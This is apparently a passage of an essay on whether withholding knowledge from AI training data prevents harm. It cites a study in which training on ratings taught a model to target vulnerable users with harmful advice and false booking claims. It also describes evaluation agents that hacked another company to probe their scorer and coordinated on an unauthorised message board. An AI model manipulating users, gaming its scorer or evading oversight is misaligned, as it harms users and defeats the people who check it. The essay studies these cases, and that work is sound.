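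Some more invented numbers show why such a small group was enough. Suppose that ordinary users approve 90 percent of responsible answers and 10 percent of harmful ones, while susceptible users approve 30 percent of responsible answers and 90 percent of harmful ones. The average approval rates are:

- always responsible: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888;
- always harmful: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116;
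- harmful only with susceptible users: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900.

Targeting susceptible users gets a model only slightly more reward than answering everyone responsibly, but that difference can be enough for training to produce targeting. A model that could not tell susceptible users from others would do best by answering everyone responsibly. To cause this harm, the model therefore needs some way of recognising susceptible users when they are rare, but not when every user is susceptible.

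The model did not need information that these users were gullible in order to target them. Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the background texts did not matter, and that the model still targeted the susceptible users when the texts no longer described them as gullible. Any clue that reliably separates the groups may be enough, so removing psychology textbooks from the training data would not necessarily prevent targeting. Withholding facts about individual users might help more. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among them. But users may reveal facts about themselves in conversation, as in the persuasion trials.

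The researchers tried to prevent the harm by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The next round of training rewarded whichever remaining answers users liked, so the model, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's heroin story, didn't need to look for an unblocked strategy.

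Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect this behaviour. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored no differently on these tests from the starting model.

### What the chatbots already knew about people

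Unlike the robot, Llama had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It could already recognise descriptions of lonely or trusting people and write encouraging replies. Training on ratings changed the situations in which it used these abilities. The method found new behaviour only by randomly sampling the model's own answers, so the model could already write every harmful answer that was rewarded. The study therefore does not show that a model without knowledge of people would have learned to target anyone.

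It is also unclear whether the model was thinking about users' beliefs. When the researchers let one of the trained models reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They suspect that training taught the model to find justifications for whatever had earned good ratings.

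Another weakness is that the users were simulated. In three of the four settings, a copy of the original Llama model supplied the ratings, so these users may have been unusually easy for the model being trained to please. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky advice unrealistic. They cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about the answers to factual and programming questions.

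These are small models from 2024, but something similar happened in a product the next year. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that several changes may have combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery was much milder than the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but it affected real users. GPT-4o had extensive knowledge of people, so this case doesn't show how much of that knowledge it needed to flatter them.

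### Signals that mislead in nature

Animals and plants provide evidence that misleading others does not require a model of their beliefs. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, then eat some of the males that come. Some orchids look and smell like female insects, so males try to mate with the flowers and end up carrying away their pollen. An orchid has no brain, so it cannot represent an insect's beliefs. Natural selection produced these tricks over many generations because plants and animals whose signals worked slightly better left more offspring. Selection can therefore produce a complicated tactic without knowledge if the earlier, simpler versions also bring some benefit.

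An individual animal can also learn to mislead. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, sometimes gives an alarm call when there is no predator and takes the food that other animals drop as they flee. The victims learn to ignore a false alarm they hear too often. Field researchers found that drongos get around this by varying their calls, including imitations of other species' alarms. A drongo could do this by noticing whether its last call worked, without knowing that its victims believe a predator is near.

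The evidence from primates is harder to interpret. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, two psychologists who collected reports of primate deception in the 1980s, described a young baboon who came across an adult female who had just dug up a root. He looked around and screamed. His mother ran over and chased the female away, and he ate the root. He may have wanted his mother to believe he was under attack. A simpler explanation is that he had screamed near someone with food before and ended up with the food.

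Later experiments narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In some, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred to take food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see, which suggests they understood what their rival saw. Critics answered that the chimpanzees might have learned a rule about where a rival is facing. In a 2016 study that tracked apes' eye movements, many of the animals looked toward where a person would wrongly expect to find something. Researchers still disagree about whether those apes were following the person's false belief or reacting to simpler features of the scene.

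When developers catch an AI misleading someone, as with CICERO's excuse about its girlfriend, they also have difficulty telling whether it used a model of the person's beliefs or a learned rule that happened to earn a reward. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a new situation in which the rule fails but a model of the person's beliefs would still work.

### AI agents and their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated the incident while working at OpenAI, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three was Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex.

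*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack involving about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. The agents had a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

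On METR's account, the AI agents that broke into another company were trying to find out how the scorer worked. An analyst who guessed that they wanted computing power, money or a way to escape would have listed knowledge of banks, servers and human operators. Not knowing how the scorer worked did not keep the agents from doing harm, and it may have given them a reason to do it. Missing knowledge had a similar effect on the AI in Soares's story.

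The agents were also trying to fool a program, so they needed to understand software and know that something was scoring them, but they hardly needed to understand human minds. Removing psychology from their training data might therefore have made little difference. But these general-purpose systems knew a great deal about people, so the incident cannot show that agents without this knowledge would have done the same.

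The agents also used an unauthorised message board to share what they found. If one agent discovers a fact that developers withheld from all of them, it can tell the others. This makes it harder to prevent communicating agents from looking up withheld information during use than to prevent a single system from doing so.

It is not yet clear whether training had rewarded similar behaviour before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training did reinforce it, the agents might partly resemble the robot hand, because they would have learned to target the scorer before the evaluation began.

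### How often blocked crimes reappear

Criminologists have studied substitution among people, which they call *displacement*, for decades. They also study its opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, in which a measure reduces crimes it does not directly target. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the practice of changing a place or product to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the review's results for five kinds of displacement.

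| What offenders might change | Times researchers checked | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The closest parallel to an AI taking another route is an offender switching to another method or type of crime. Researchers found such switches in 47 of 189 checks, about a quarter. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. In the 13 evaluations that allowed crime prevented to be compared with crime moved to other places, the measures prevented more than they moved, on average. After New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s, for example, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign that offenders had turned to robbing banks.

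These percentages are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says in *Appendix A* to the same guide that reviewers only recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, and that many evaluations were too weak to show whether it had occurred. The figures also count checks, with more than five per evaluation, so they do not mean that displacement followed 26 percent of the measures. Some displacement also does not appear in the data, for instance when an offender moves to another district or takes up internet fraud.

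Offenders' limited knowledge partly explains these low figures, which is encouraging for prerequisite analysis. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, most offenders know only a few ways to commit crimes, learned from friends and experience, and they tend to stick to familiar places, targets and methods. Even highly motivated offenders need time to learn new methods, so blocking their usual one reduces crime for a while. Many others give up because the alternative is not worth the trouble.

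### Terrorist attacks after metal detectors

Terrorist groups seem to switch methods much more readily. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings decreased, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage-takings inside buildings increased. When governments fortified embassies, hostage-takings inside buildings declined in the long run and assassinations increased.

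Metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats. Enders and Sandler call some kinds of attack substitutes, which replace one another, and others complements, which rise and fall together. A measure against one attack can therefore also reduce its complements, much as removing knowledge of computing blocked two routes in the worked example.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met their standards. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, summarises their results from five studies of airport security. Stricter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with Enders's finding, described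 in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, had replaced hijackings one for one.

Four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so the five are not independent evidence. A statistically insignificant effect doesn't prove that the total number of attacks stayed the same. A count of attacks also doesn't measure their severity, and a kidnapping may harm fewer people than the hijacking it replaces.

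*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) also concludes that terrorist groups change their mix of attacks in response to what governments do. When governments cut off terrorist funding after the attacks of 2001, groups soon switched to other sources of money, such as ransom payments, and other ways to move it.

### From offenders to AI systems

The two sets of results probably differ in large part because the offenders differ. An occasional shoplifter has little reason to travel to another shop. A terrorist group has a lasting goal, several people who can plan, and knowledge of more than one kind of attack. Prerequisite analysis assumes an AI with the skill and motive to cause harm, so the terrorist group is the closer comparison.

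However, neither comparison is close, because the measures did not remove knowledge. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), defensive measures are meant to make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. A group that could no longer get a gun onto an aircraft still knew how to hijack one and how to kidnap a diplomat. If an exclusion had removed knowledge that both plans needed, the group could not have switched between them so easily. The terrorism figures may therefore overstate how often a system would get around a well-chosen exclusion.

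They could also understate it, because an AI may be able to look for alternatives with less effort than people can. Suppose that a crime is worth 10 points to an offender, that the effort and risk of an alternative method subtract 6, and that finding and learning the method subtracts another 5. The offender would lose 1 point by switching, so giving up is better. If finding and learning the same method subtracted only half a point for an AI system, the system would gain 3.5 points by switching. A system that can run many copies of itself, search the internet and try again after each failure might find and learn methods this easily.

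Easy searching could also reduce the diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls outside the protected area too. This happens partly because offenders don't know how far the new measure reaches, so they avoid places it doesn't cover. A system that could test thousands of options would soon learn which ones remained open.

Crime and terrorism studies also cover many incidents, and a preventive measure counts as a success if the total falls. That standard is sensible for small frauds by an AI, where stopping three quarters of them would be a real gain, but poor for harm on the scale of a takeover, because one open route could be enough.
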